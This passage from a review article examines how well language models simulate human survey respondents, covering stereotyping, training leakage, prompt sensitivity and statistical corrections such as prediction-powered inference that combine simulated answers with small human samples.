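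When a model describes a typical member of a group, it may also be describing an outsider's idea of that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, recruited 3,200 Americans. Some answered questions as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023 then answered as members of the same 16 groups.

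The researchers used six measures of similarity for each model to check whether the simulated answers were closer to the members' own words or to the imitations. When the question was what life is like as a member of the group, the simulations were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration, one simulated person with impaired vision mentioned not being able to see the faces of people at the border. The pattern did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

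Wang and colleagues point out that people rarely state their identity when they write online. Text that mentions a group is often written by someone outside it, so a prompt that names the group may lead the model to imitate outsiders. To test this, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers often moved closer to those of Black men and women, though not all the way. This supports the explanation for race, but names can't replace a label such as "person with impaired vision", because no name signals that trait.

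Their explanation for the lack of variety within groups is weaker. They attribute it to the basic training objective, cross-entropy, which they say rewards the most likely text. But cross-entropy rewards matching the whole distribution. If 60% of women hold one view and 40% another, a model that predicts 60 and 40 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 95 and 5 has a higher loss of 1.23. Base models also produce more variety, which suggests that much of the flattening happens after pretraining.

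More information about the person reduces stereotyping. Park and colleagues checked whether simulated answers agreed more often with the real person or with a simulation based only on demographics. Simulations built from short self-descriptions agreed more often with the demographic simulation, by 15.6 percentage points, while those built from interviews and surveys agreed more often with the real person, by 3.6 points.

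### Under-represented people and excess knowledge

People who write little online, or whose writing developers leave out of the training data, have less influence on a model. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026, draft) cites findings that models predict educated, liberal, white American men best and match older adults, Mormons and widowed people poorly. To isolate the effect of missing text, researchers would have to train two models on data that differs only in how much text from underrepresented people it includes.

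The indirect evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of training text causes these failures. In SimBench, the best model was far more accurate about African opinions than Latin American ones, which such a shortage doesn't obviously explain. Sometimes the model has learned about a population, but the prompt doesn't get it to use what it learned. Suchecki and Florès cite a study in which adding the country's name to the prompt raised the correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

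Shor and colleagues argue that simulation does worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but when they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 30 policy questions, its average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 points for white Republicans. The model identified the majority view on half of the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans. Only 121 respondents were Black Republicans, so some of the real majorities in that group may be uncertain.

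Simulated respondents also know too much and seldom answer "don't know". Post-training is a plausible cause, since developers reward assistants for correct and helpful replies. The training text may contribute too, as people with no opinion on a subject rarely write about it. Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison can't settle this because it covered only opinions and left out people who refused to answer.

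*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) includes pairs of questions that are identical except that one offers a "don't know" option. Giving such pairs to people and to a model before and after post-training would show whether post-training makes the model less likely to choose that option.

### Training leakage

Leakage can hide a simulation's failures, though it doesn't cause them. A model that was trained on a survey's results can reproduce them without being able to predict a new survey. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a test for memorisation in which researchers give a model the start of a passage and check whether it completes the rest word for word. For example, a model that is given "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age" has almost certainly memorised that sentence, which appears in a mathematics benchmark.

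A model can fail this test and still have an unfair advantage, because its training data may include a news report that describes the findings in different words. Hu and colleagues argue that leakage is less of a problem when models predict percentages instead of individual answers, but this protection is limited because pollsters routinely publish percentages.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of software that finds security flaws, tested how much leakage raises scores by deliberately adding between 20% and 100% of the test examples to models' training data. Scores rose almost in proportion to the share added. Each model was trained on the data ten times, so a survey that appears once in a huge collection of text would probably have a smaller effect.

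The better protection is to use studies whose results can't be in the model's training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 simulation studies, only one of which compared models with human forecasters on new scenarios. That study covered the 70 survey experiments described earlier, and the model's accuracy stayed high on the unpublished ones.

A 2026 survey of Silicon Valley developers gave a much worse result. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, chose it because many of its questions were new. They had five AI systems each answer the questionnaire as 420 simulated respondents, as many as in the human survey. The simulations got the developers' demographics and party balance roughly right, and matched the common view that technology both helps and harms democracy.

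The simulations missed the surprising findings. Among the real developers, 74% would build a feature that restricted people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with about 30% of the simulated ones. Political centrists were the least concerned about technology's effects, but the simulations portrayed them as the sensible middle. The five simulations resembled one another more than they resembled the real developers, so a researcher who checked the results by comparing models would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

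Miklian and colleagues suggest that the models repeated conventional wisdom because nobody had documented these attitudes. For the question about harmful features, post-training is an equally good explanation, since AI companies train assistants to refuse harmful requests. Testing base models, which have had no post-training, would help separate the two explanations. If they also predicted that most developers would refuse, the training text would be the more likely cause.

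### Wording, order and temperature

Small changes to a prompt can alter the answers, but some matter more than others. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found only small differences between several ways of telling a model to answer consistently. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* found the same main patterns whether the prompt asked the model to play the respondent or to predict the answer. Huang and Diggans likewise found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording.

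The order of the information can matter more. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Support for more border patrols ranged from 32% to 38%, the narrowest range of the 30 questions. Some of this variation may be randomness in the model's answers, and running one fixed order 100 times would show how much.

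The order of the answer options matters too. Shor and colleagues report that *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models preferred whichever option was labelled "A". Randomising the order removed this preference but left the answers close to random. The models' apparent opinions in that study had come mostly from the layout of the question.

Earlier questions can also influence later answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that this influence varies with the model, the post-trained release and the system prompt. Putting a whole questionnaire in one prompt may therefore give different results from asking each question separately.

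*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* ran nine experiments under 144 combinations of settings and found that raising the temperature widened the narrow spread of simulated answers, bringing it closer to the human one. But *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* points out that higher temperatures also pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model's probabilities for answers 1 to 5 are as follows.

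| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 4.39 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 5% | 11% | 17% | 26% | 41% | 3.87 | 1.21 |

The spread increases by a third, but the average falls by half a point. If people's true average was 4.4, the researcher has replaced an error in the spread with an error in the average.

Raising the temperature also adds little variation when a model is nearly certain. An answer with a 99% probability at a temperature of 1 still has a 96% probability at 1.5. Grief-Albert and colleagues' assistants remained too uniform at that setting. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated runs added variation equal to only 12% of the real disagreement among people with the same profile. Even the right amount of random variation wouldn't reflect the particular experiences that make people disagree.

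### Choosing among many set-ups

Cummins tried 252 combinations of model, temperature, persona detail and question format on data from 85 people. Each person had completed two questionnaires, one on belief in a just world and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans. The two correlated at 0.26 in the human data, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

A researcher could therefore have reported a strong positive relation, a negative one or none at all, and defended the settings in each case. This could happen without dishonesty, because someone who keeps adjusting the prompt until the results look sensible will tend to stop when they match expectations. One of the most accurate set-ups used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. When only the temperature was changed, the correlation was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

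The human sample had only 85 people, which makes the simulations look worse than they were. When Cummins split the sample in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the typical simulation's error of 0.26.

In a second test, with 500 people, Cummins repeated a task from Argyle and colleagues, who had reported in 2023 that GPT-3 reproduced the relations among a set of political and demographic variables. Of the 66 set-ups tried, 53 gave usable results. The correlation between the real and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original simulation. The best set-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full information about each person, was among the worse ones in the first test.

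Past success is therefore a poor guide to which set-up will work on a new question. It is safer to choose a set-up using half of the human data and test it on the other half, but only with enough people. In the larger study, the chosen set-up's correlation fell slightly on the second half, from 0.88 to 0.80. In the smaller one, the error rose from 0.003 to 0.381. Cummins recommends registering the plan in advance and reporting the results of all reasonable set-ups, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

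### Changes between model generations

Newer models improve some results and make others worse. In Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, nine models rated how much various claims could harm particular groups, using a six-point scale. The researchers expected men and women to differ on claims about abortion but not on harmless claims such as "a circle is round". The table compares older and newer models in this study and two others.

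| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched, interview simulations | 65.6% (GPT-4o) | 69.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Park and colleagues |
| Policy answers matched | 69.9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 70.5% (GPT-5 mini) | Shor and colleagues |
| Average error in support for a policy | 10.2 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 14.0 points (GPT-5 mini) | Shor and colleagues |
| Gender gap on harmless claims | 0.72 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024) | 0.11 (GPT-5 mini) | Neumann and colleagues |
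| Gender gap on abortion claims | 2.37 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024) | −0.10 (GPT-5 mini) | Neumann and colleagues |

GPT-5 mini is a small model, so these rows may understate how much the largest models have improved. Larger models estimate a population's answers more accurately. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated percentages with an error of 0.142, compared with 0.185 for the best smaller model.

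A model update can replace one error with its opposite. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a false gender gap on harmless claims and a very large one on abortion, while GPT-5 mini produced almost no gap on either. The abortion gap also fell between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 3.42 in the June 2023 version to 2.05 in the November version.

Neumann and colleagues also checked whether each model's ratings were consistent with one another. For example, if men rate a claim 2 on average and women rate it 4, people overall can't average 5. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed a test that required consistency on 80% of claims, and GPT-5 mini did not do much better than the older models.

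Simulations also still exaggerate experimental effects. One of Park and colleagues' experiments needed 94 people per group to detect the real effect. The effect GPT-4o simulated from interviews was large enough to need only 53, and the one Claude Opus 5.5 simulated needed only 20. Claude Opus 5.5, the newer model, exaggerated more than GPT-4o in three of the four experiments with clear human effects, even though it predicted individual survey answers better.

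## What can simulated data support when real data are scarce?

A researcher who can't afford a survey could simulate one and analyse the answers as if they came from people. The accuracy of this plain substitution depends mainly on bias, the systematic error that remains however many people the researcher simulates. If $b$ is the bias, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the simulated answers and $N$ the number of simulated respondents, the expected squared error is

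$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The average answer from a random sample of $n$ real people is unbiased, so its expected squared error is the human variance divided by $n$. Peng and colleagues' digital twins typically had a bias of 0.35 human standard deviations. With that bias, even unlimited simulated answers estimate an average only about as well as eight real people ($1/0.35^2$). By the same calculation, Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, with a typical bias of 0.31, are equivalent to about ten people, and their simulations from interviews and surveys, with a typical bias of 0.16, to about 39. The bias on any one question may be much larger or smaller, and a researcher without human answers can't tell which.

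*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) defends substitution after a calibration step. Researchers collect 500 pairs of human and simulated answers, use them to estimate the bias and the spread, and enlarge the simulated sample to allow for both. In one example, an experiment on political attitudes needs 100 people per condition to detect a difference of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated bias is 0.002, and the simulated answers have 1.15 times the human variance, so the simulated experiment needs

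$$\frac{100\times1.15}{(1-0.002/0.06)^2}\approx123$$

participants per condition. But the calibration takes 500 people, and the human experiment would have taken 200. Calibration could still pay off if it served many experiments, provided that the bias stayed the same from one to the next. The estimate of the bias is also uncertain. With the variances in the example, chance would typically move it by about 0.01, so the true bias could easily be a third of the effect. A larger simulated sample makes the effect easier to detect but leaves that bias in the result.

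### Accurate answers and wrong regressions

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, in *Large Language Models*, work out when a model's output can safely replace human measurements. One condition is no training leakage, meaning that the model was not trained on the material used to test it. Researchers can ensure this by testing a model with fixed, published parameters on material that appeared after its release. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably prevent leakage.

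They also require the substitution to preserve the moment conditions, which are the averages that define an estimate. For example, the mean is the number $\mu$ that makes the average of $Y-\mu$ equal zero, and a regression coefficient makes a similar average equal zero. If the averages come out the same with simulated answers as with human ones, so does the estimate. For a regression that explains people's answers, the result is

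$$\beta_{\text{simulated}}=\beta_{\text{human}}+\beta_{\text{error}}$$

Here $\beta_{\text{error}}$ is the coefficient from a regression of the simulation's errors on the same explanatory variables. The errors can be related to those variables even when the simulation is highly accurate.

Suppose 1,000 urban and 1,000 rural residents say whether they would use a new night bus, and two simulations each correctly predict 90% of the residents' answers.

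| | Urban "yes" | Rural "yes" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Simulation with random errors | 34% | 26% | 8 points |
| Simulation with errors that depend on area | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

In the second row, every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, which shrinks the gap by a fifth. In the last row, the simulation changes 100 urban residents from "yes" to "no" and 100 rural residents from "no" to "yes", which reverses the gap.

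In the simulation mentioned earlier, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), regressions using 90% accurate document labels gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Labelling more documents this way would only narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each, and estimated how the labels related to later share returns. The estimates varied in both size and direction. Without human labels, a researcher could not have known which estimate to believe.

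Their remedy is to collect human labels for a small random sample, estimate $\beta_{\text{error}}$ from it and subtract that estimate. They tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by topic. With human labels for 250 of 5,000 bills, the correction removed nearly all the bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Simulated respondents add less information, because a person's profile reveals much less about their opinions than the text of a bill usually reveals about its topic.

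### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a general method of this kind. Suppose 200 randomly chosen residents rate a city's parks out of 10, and a language model simulates ratings for those 200 and for 10,000 other residents.

| Ratings | Average |
|---|---|
| Simulated, 10,000 other residents | 6.9 |
| Simulated, the 200 residents | 6.8 |
| Real, the 200 residents | 6.2 |

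Among the 200, real ratings are 0.6 lower than simulated ones. The method adds this gap to the large simulated average, giving 6.9 − 0.6, or 6.3. If $f$ is a simulated answer and $y$ a real one, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)$$

We can also write the same sum starting from the residents' real average, as 6.2 + (6.9 − 6.8). Both simulated averages contain the simulation's bias, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The remaining 0.1 is evidence that the 200 residents happened to be slightly harder to please than the rest of the city, so the method adds it to their average to compensate.

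If the simulation is poor, that 0.1 may be mostly noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. When there are very many simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2-2\lambda r\sigma_y\sigma_f+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

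Here $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, and $r$ is their correlation across people. The variance is smallest when $\lambda=r\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, which leaves

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2(1-r^2)}{n}$$

Surveying $n/(1-r^2)$ people, the effective sample size, would give the same variance without a simulation. The table shows the effective sample size for 200 people, assuming that real and simulated answers vary equally.

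| Correlation | Effective sample, best weight | Effective sample, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |

At a correlation of 0.2, about the average for Peng and colleagues' twins, the best weighting adds as much precision as interviewing eight more people. The untuned method is worse than ignoring the simulation, because it adds more noise than information and reduces the effective sample from 200 people to 125. The untuned method helps only if the correlation $r$ is greater than $\sigma_f/2\sigma_y$, where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the spreads of the simulated and human answers. This threshold is 0.5 when the spreads are equal. Variance compression, usually a fault, makes the untuned method less harmful. If the simulated answers had 70% of the human spread, the effective sample at a correlation of 0.2 would be 165 instead of 125.

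Extra simulated respondents help here, but only up to a limit. With a correlation of 0.7 and the best weight, simulating 200 other residents gives an effective sample of 265, and simulating 10,000 gives 385. The effective sample cannot exceed 392, however many residents are simulated.

### The cost of a small human sample

The calculation so far assumes that the researcher knows the best weight, but in practice it has to be estimated from the human answers. *PPI++* promises estimates that "always improve on" those from human answers alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this guarantee holds only for large samples. With a small one, errors in the estimated weight can outweigh the benefit. If the data follow a bell curve, the method improves on the human average only when

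$$r>\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

A simulation helps only if its correlation exceeds 0.24 when there are 20 human answers, or 0.10 when there are 100. A simulation with a correlation of 0.2 needs at least 28 human answers to help.

Using the same answers to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate can also make confidence intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample in half, estimating the weight on each half, applying it to the other and averaging the two results. Splitting the sample raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 answers and 0.14 with 100. A researcher with only 20 answers can't use them to tell whether the simulation is good enough, so they need another reason to believe it is.

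The basic idea is much older than language models. Mani and colleagues note that both versions are equivalent to estimators from survey statistics, which has long used easily collected information about a whole population to improve estimates from a small sample. Like those estimators, both versions depend on how researchers choose the people they survey. If only park enthusiasts answer, the measured gap between real and simulated ratings will be wrong for everyone else.

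The sample doesn't have to represent every group equally, as long as the researcher knows each person's chance of selection. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, gives each person a corrected answer:

$$\tilde y=f+\frac{R}{\pi}(y-f)$$

Here $\pi$ is the person's chance of selection, and $R$ is 1 for those selected and 0 for the rest. If a researcher interviews one in 20 young people and one in 100 older people, each young interviewee's gap counts 20 times and each older interviewee's 100 times. The corrected answers can be used in a regression as well as an average, and the result is valid in large samples however biased the simulation is. For volunteers, whose chance of taking part is unknown, Hullman and colleagues describe an extension that reweights them to resemble the population and remains valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is correct.

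David Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, in what they call a mixed subjects design, a study that combines real and simulated participants. Hullman and colleagues report that this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

Better models could raise that figure, but only so far, because people are inconsistent. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers still need simulated answers once they have enough human ones to measure the bias reliably. A 13% gain might matter for an expensive health trial, but for a cheap online survey it would be simpler to recruit a few more people.

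### Tests with 74 and 100 people

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested prompting, fine-tuning and correction on three survey questions. One asked 8,500 Americans to list everything they had eaten the day before, and the researchers calculated calories from the lists. The other two came from a Pew panel and were about living standards and the Supreme Court, with just under 700 respondents each. The researchers simulated every respondent with four small models and used 100 people's real answers for the correction. The error below is the distance from the true average, as a percentage of that average, averaged over the three questions. The last two columns cover only the diet question.

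| Simulation | Error, uncorrected | Error, weight of 1 | Error, tuned weight | Effective sample, weight of 1 | Effective sample, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | −51% | +6% |
| Persona from earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | −61% | +14% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | −33% | +3% |
| Fine-tuned on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | −73% | +1% |

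The answers from the 100 people account for most of the fall in error from more than 30% to less than 6%. The tuned weights on the simulated answers averaged only 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the human averages. The remaining error is also about what a survey of 100 people would have without a simulation. For example, if answers about living standards have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 100 people would typically miss the true figure by about 3%.

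The effective sample size is therefore the better measure of what the simulation added, and its largest gain was 14%. That gain came from personas that summarised what each person had eaten on an earlier day. A simple regression on that day's calories might have done as well. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, a talk about this research, Gligorić puts the cost of a four-week survey at \$20,000. If the whole cost were proportional to the number of respondents, a 14% gain would save about \$2,500.

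Choi and colleagues used even fewer people, a pilot of 74 respondents, to simulate the rest of a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans judged 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. For each person, they calculated discernment, the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. Their structural score compares how 12 personal characteristics relate to discernment in the real and simulated data, where 1 is a perfect match.

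| Simulation | Structural score | Earth mover's distance | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned to write the answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
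| Fine-tuned to choose among fixed options | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The fine-tuned model in the last row did best on all three measures. The other fine-tuned model learned from the same 74 people but did worse than a plain prompt that asked about one claim at a time. Each result comes from a single pilot and a single training run, so the ranking could change with a different 74 people. The best model's structural score was only 0.40 among the 215 conservatives, though the margin of error for that group was wide.

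Correction improved the worst of the four prompted simulations but made the best ones less accurate. The true average rating of the false claims was 2.04. Before correction, the simulations' averages ranged from 1.77 to 2.06. Afterwards, all four were 2.11 or 2.12, because the corrected averages depended almost entirely on the pilot, including its chance error. A researcher with only the pilot could not have known which simulations were already accurate.

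Correcting an estimate doesn't fix the simulated answers behind it. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted every simulated diet by the amount that corrected the overall average, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Reliable estimates for women need a correction based on real women's answers, but a sample of 100 people soon becomes too small when a researcher divides it into groups.

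### Dividing scarce human answers

Human answers can help to build a simulation or to correct it, but the same answers can't simply do both. A model that has memorised the pilot makes no errors on it, so the measured gap is zero even if the model is wrong about everyone else. For example, one of Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned models rated the false claims 1.57 on average before correction and 1.58 after it, still far below the true average of 2.04.

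Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest, at about 1%, when they used 20% of the answers for fine-tuning, and it rose to about 3% when they used 60% or more. They recommend reserving most answers for correction.

That advice leaves out a third option, which is to average all 1,000 answers without a simulation. If a share $s$ of $n$ answers goes to fine-tuning, the effective sample is

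$$\frac{(1-s)n}{1-r^2}$$

This exceeds $n$ only if $r^2$ is greater than $s$. Setting aside 20% of the answers for training therefore helps only if the fine-tuned model's correlation with people is above 0.45. Krsteski and colleagues' gains over using only the people left for correction were about 1% or less, far too small to make up for the answers used for training. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the training answers already exist from an earlier survey, or when the model will be used for many other questions.

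*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses every human answer for both training and correction, but never for the same model. It divides the human sample into parts, trains a model on all but one part and measures the model's errors on the part left out, then repeats this for every part. In the paper's experiments, this gave narrower confidence intervals than using half the answers for training. With a language model, it would require several rounds of fine-tuning.

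When a survey is too long for everyone to answer all of it, researchers also have to decide how many people answer each question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, assign more people to the questions whose simulated answers are harder to correct. They call the variance left after the best correction the rectification difficulty, $A$, which for an average is $\sigma_y^2(1-r^2)$. If all questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the number of people assigned to each should be proportional to $\sqrt{A}$.

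Suppose $A$ is 1 for one question and 0.25 for another, and the budget covers 300 answers. The rule gives 200 to the harder question and 100 to the easier one. The combined squared error is then 10% lower than with 150 each.

Nobody knows $A$ for a new question, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a statistical model to predict it from the question's wording, using earlier questions that had both real and simulated answers. They tested the method on Twin-2K-500 and on a large American election survey.

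| | Twin-2K-500 | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the best weight was zero | 26 of 68 | 40 of 133 |
| Fall in squared error from tuned correction alone | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Fall with people reallocated as well | 11.4% | 10.5% |

For about a third of the questions, it was best to ignore the simulated answers. Most of the improvement came from asking some questions of more people and others of fewer. Some of this improvement might be possible without a language model, because $A$ is also higher for questions on which people disagree more. Survey statisticians have allocated larger samples to more variable groups since the 1930s.

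### When there are no real answers

All these corrections need at least a few real answers. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that a researcher who has none should first ask whether anyone could collect some. If so, they see no good substitute for collecting them. Comparing several models doesn't help much, because they were trained on overlapping text and tend to make related errors. If 60% of the combinations of model and prompt show a positive effect and 40% a negative one, the majority is weak evidence about people.

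Researchers disagree about what uncorrected simulations can support. Hullman and colleagues accept them for exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses worth testing, but not for confirmatory research, which tests them. Austin Kozlowski and James Evans, whom they cite, are more optimistic and suggest that a close match with people in one setting may justify simulating another where human data are difficult or impossible to obtain. But researchers can't tell from that match how large the errors will be in the new setting, and the evidence on familiar and unfamiliar survey questions suggests that errors can be much larger there.

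The case for exploratory use is stronger because people still provide the final test. Suppose a charity has 100 ideas for an appeal, ten of which would work, and can afford to test 20 on people. A random 20 would include two good ideas on average. If the 20 ideas a simulation ranked highest included five good ones, the charity would find those five, and the tests on people would reject the other 15. The benefit depends on how well the simulation ranks ideas. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Manning and colleagues in which simulations predicted the correct direction for 10 of 12 effects. Both failures were among the smaller effects, and many real effects in social science are small.

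Exploratory use also has a drawback that is easy to overlook, because nobody tests the ideas that researchers discard after simulation. Language models are probably better at predicting reactions to a written message than to a tone of voice or a gesture. If laboratories screen every idea by simulation, they may drift towards questions that suit language models and believe that they have searched more widely than they have. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside the human results, which would gradually show how far the rankings can be trusted.

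Pretesting a questionnaire on simulated respondents carries less risk, since real people will answer the final version. Gligorić gives three ways to ask about fruit: how often people eat it, how many servings they have on an average day, and whether they ate any yesterday. A researcher could find that nearly all the simulated respondents give the same answer to one version. But simulated respondents may understand a question that confuses real people, so finding no problems doesn't show that the wording is clear. The researcher would still want to try the questionnaire on a few people.

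Gligorić also proposes using simulations to decide whom to interview, with more interviews where the model is least confident. A poor choice would make the survey less precise but wouldn't bias it, as long as the researcher records each person's chance of selection and uses a correction such as the one from Egami and colleagues.

A researcher can sometimes make a justified claim about situations that no one has tested. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton in which the researcher first lists every situation of interest, such as all versions of an economic game with different numbers of players and sums of money. People then play a random selection of the versions, and the researcher measures how well the simulation predicts their choices. Because the selection is random, the result estimates the simulation's accuracy across the whole list, with a margin of error,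 even if the model has memorised some of the games. The estimate doesn't apply to games outside the list.

That method can't help with a group that no one can sample, but researchers can interview a few members of some supposedly unreachable groups. A researcher studying central bankers might persuade ten of them to talk. If those ten were fairly typical, their average answer would be slightly more accurate than the average from any number of simulated bankers with a bias of 0.35 standard deviations. The interviews could also reveal concerns that the simulation missed.

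Researchers can't interview people from the past, but they can partly check simulations of them against surviving surveys, letters and diaries. For example, they could test whether a model reproduces the answers to an obscure poll from 1950 before using it to simulate answers to questions the pollsters never asked. A match would be encouraging only if the model hadn't been trained on the poll's results. The people who left letters and diaries also may not have been typical. For a riskier version of the Stanford prison experiment, researchers don't have even this kind of check. A simulation could suggest what might happen, but they would have no measurement of its error to help them judge whether real people would do the same.
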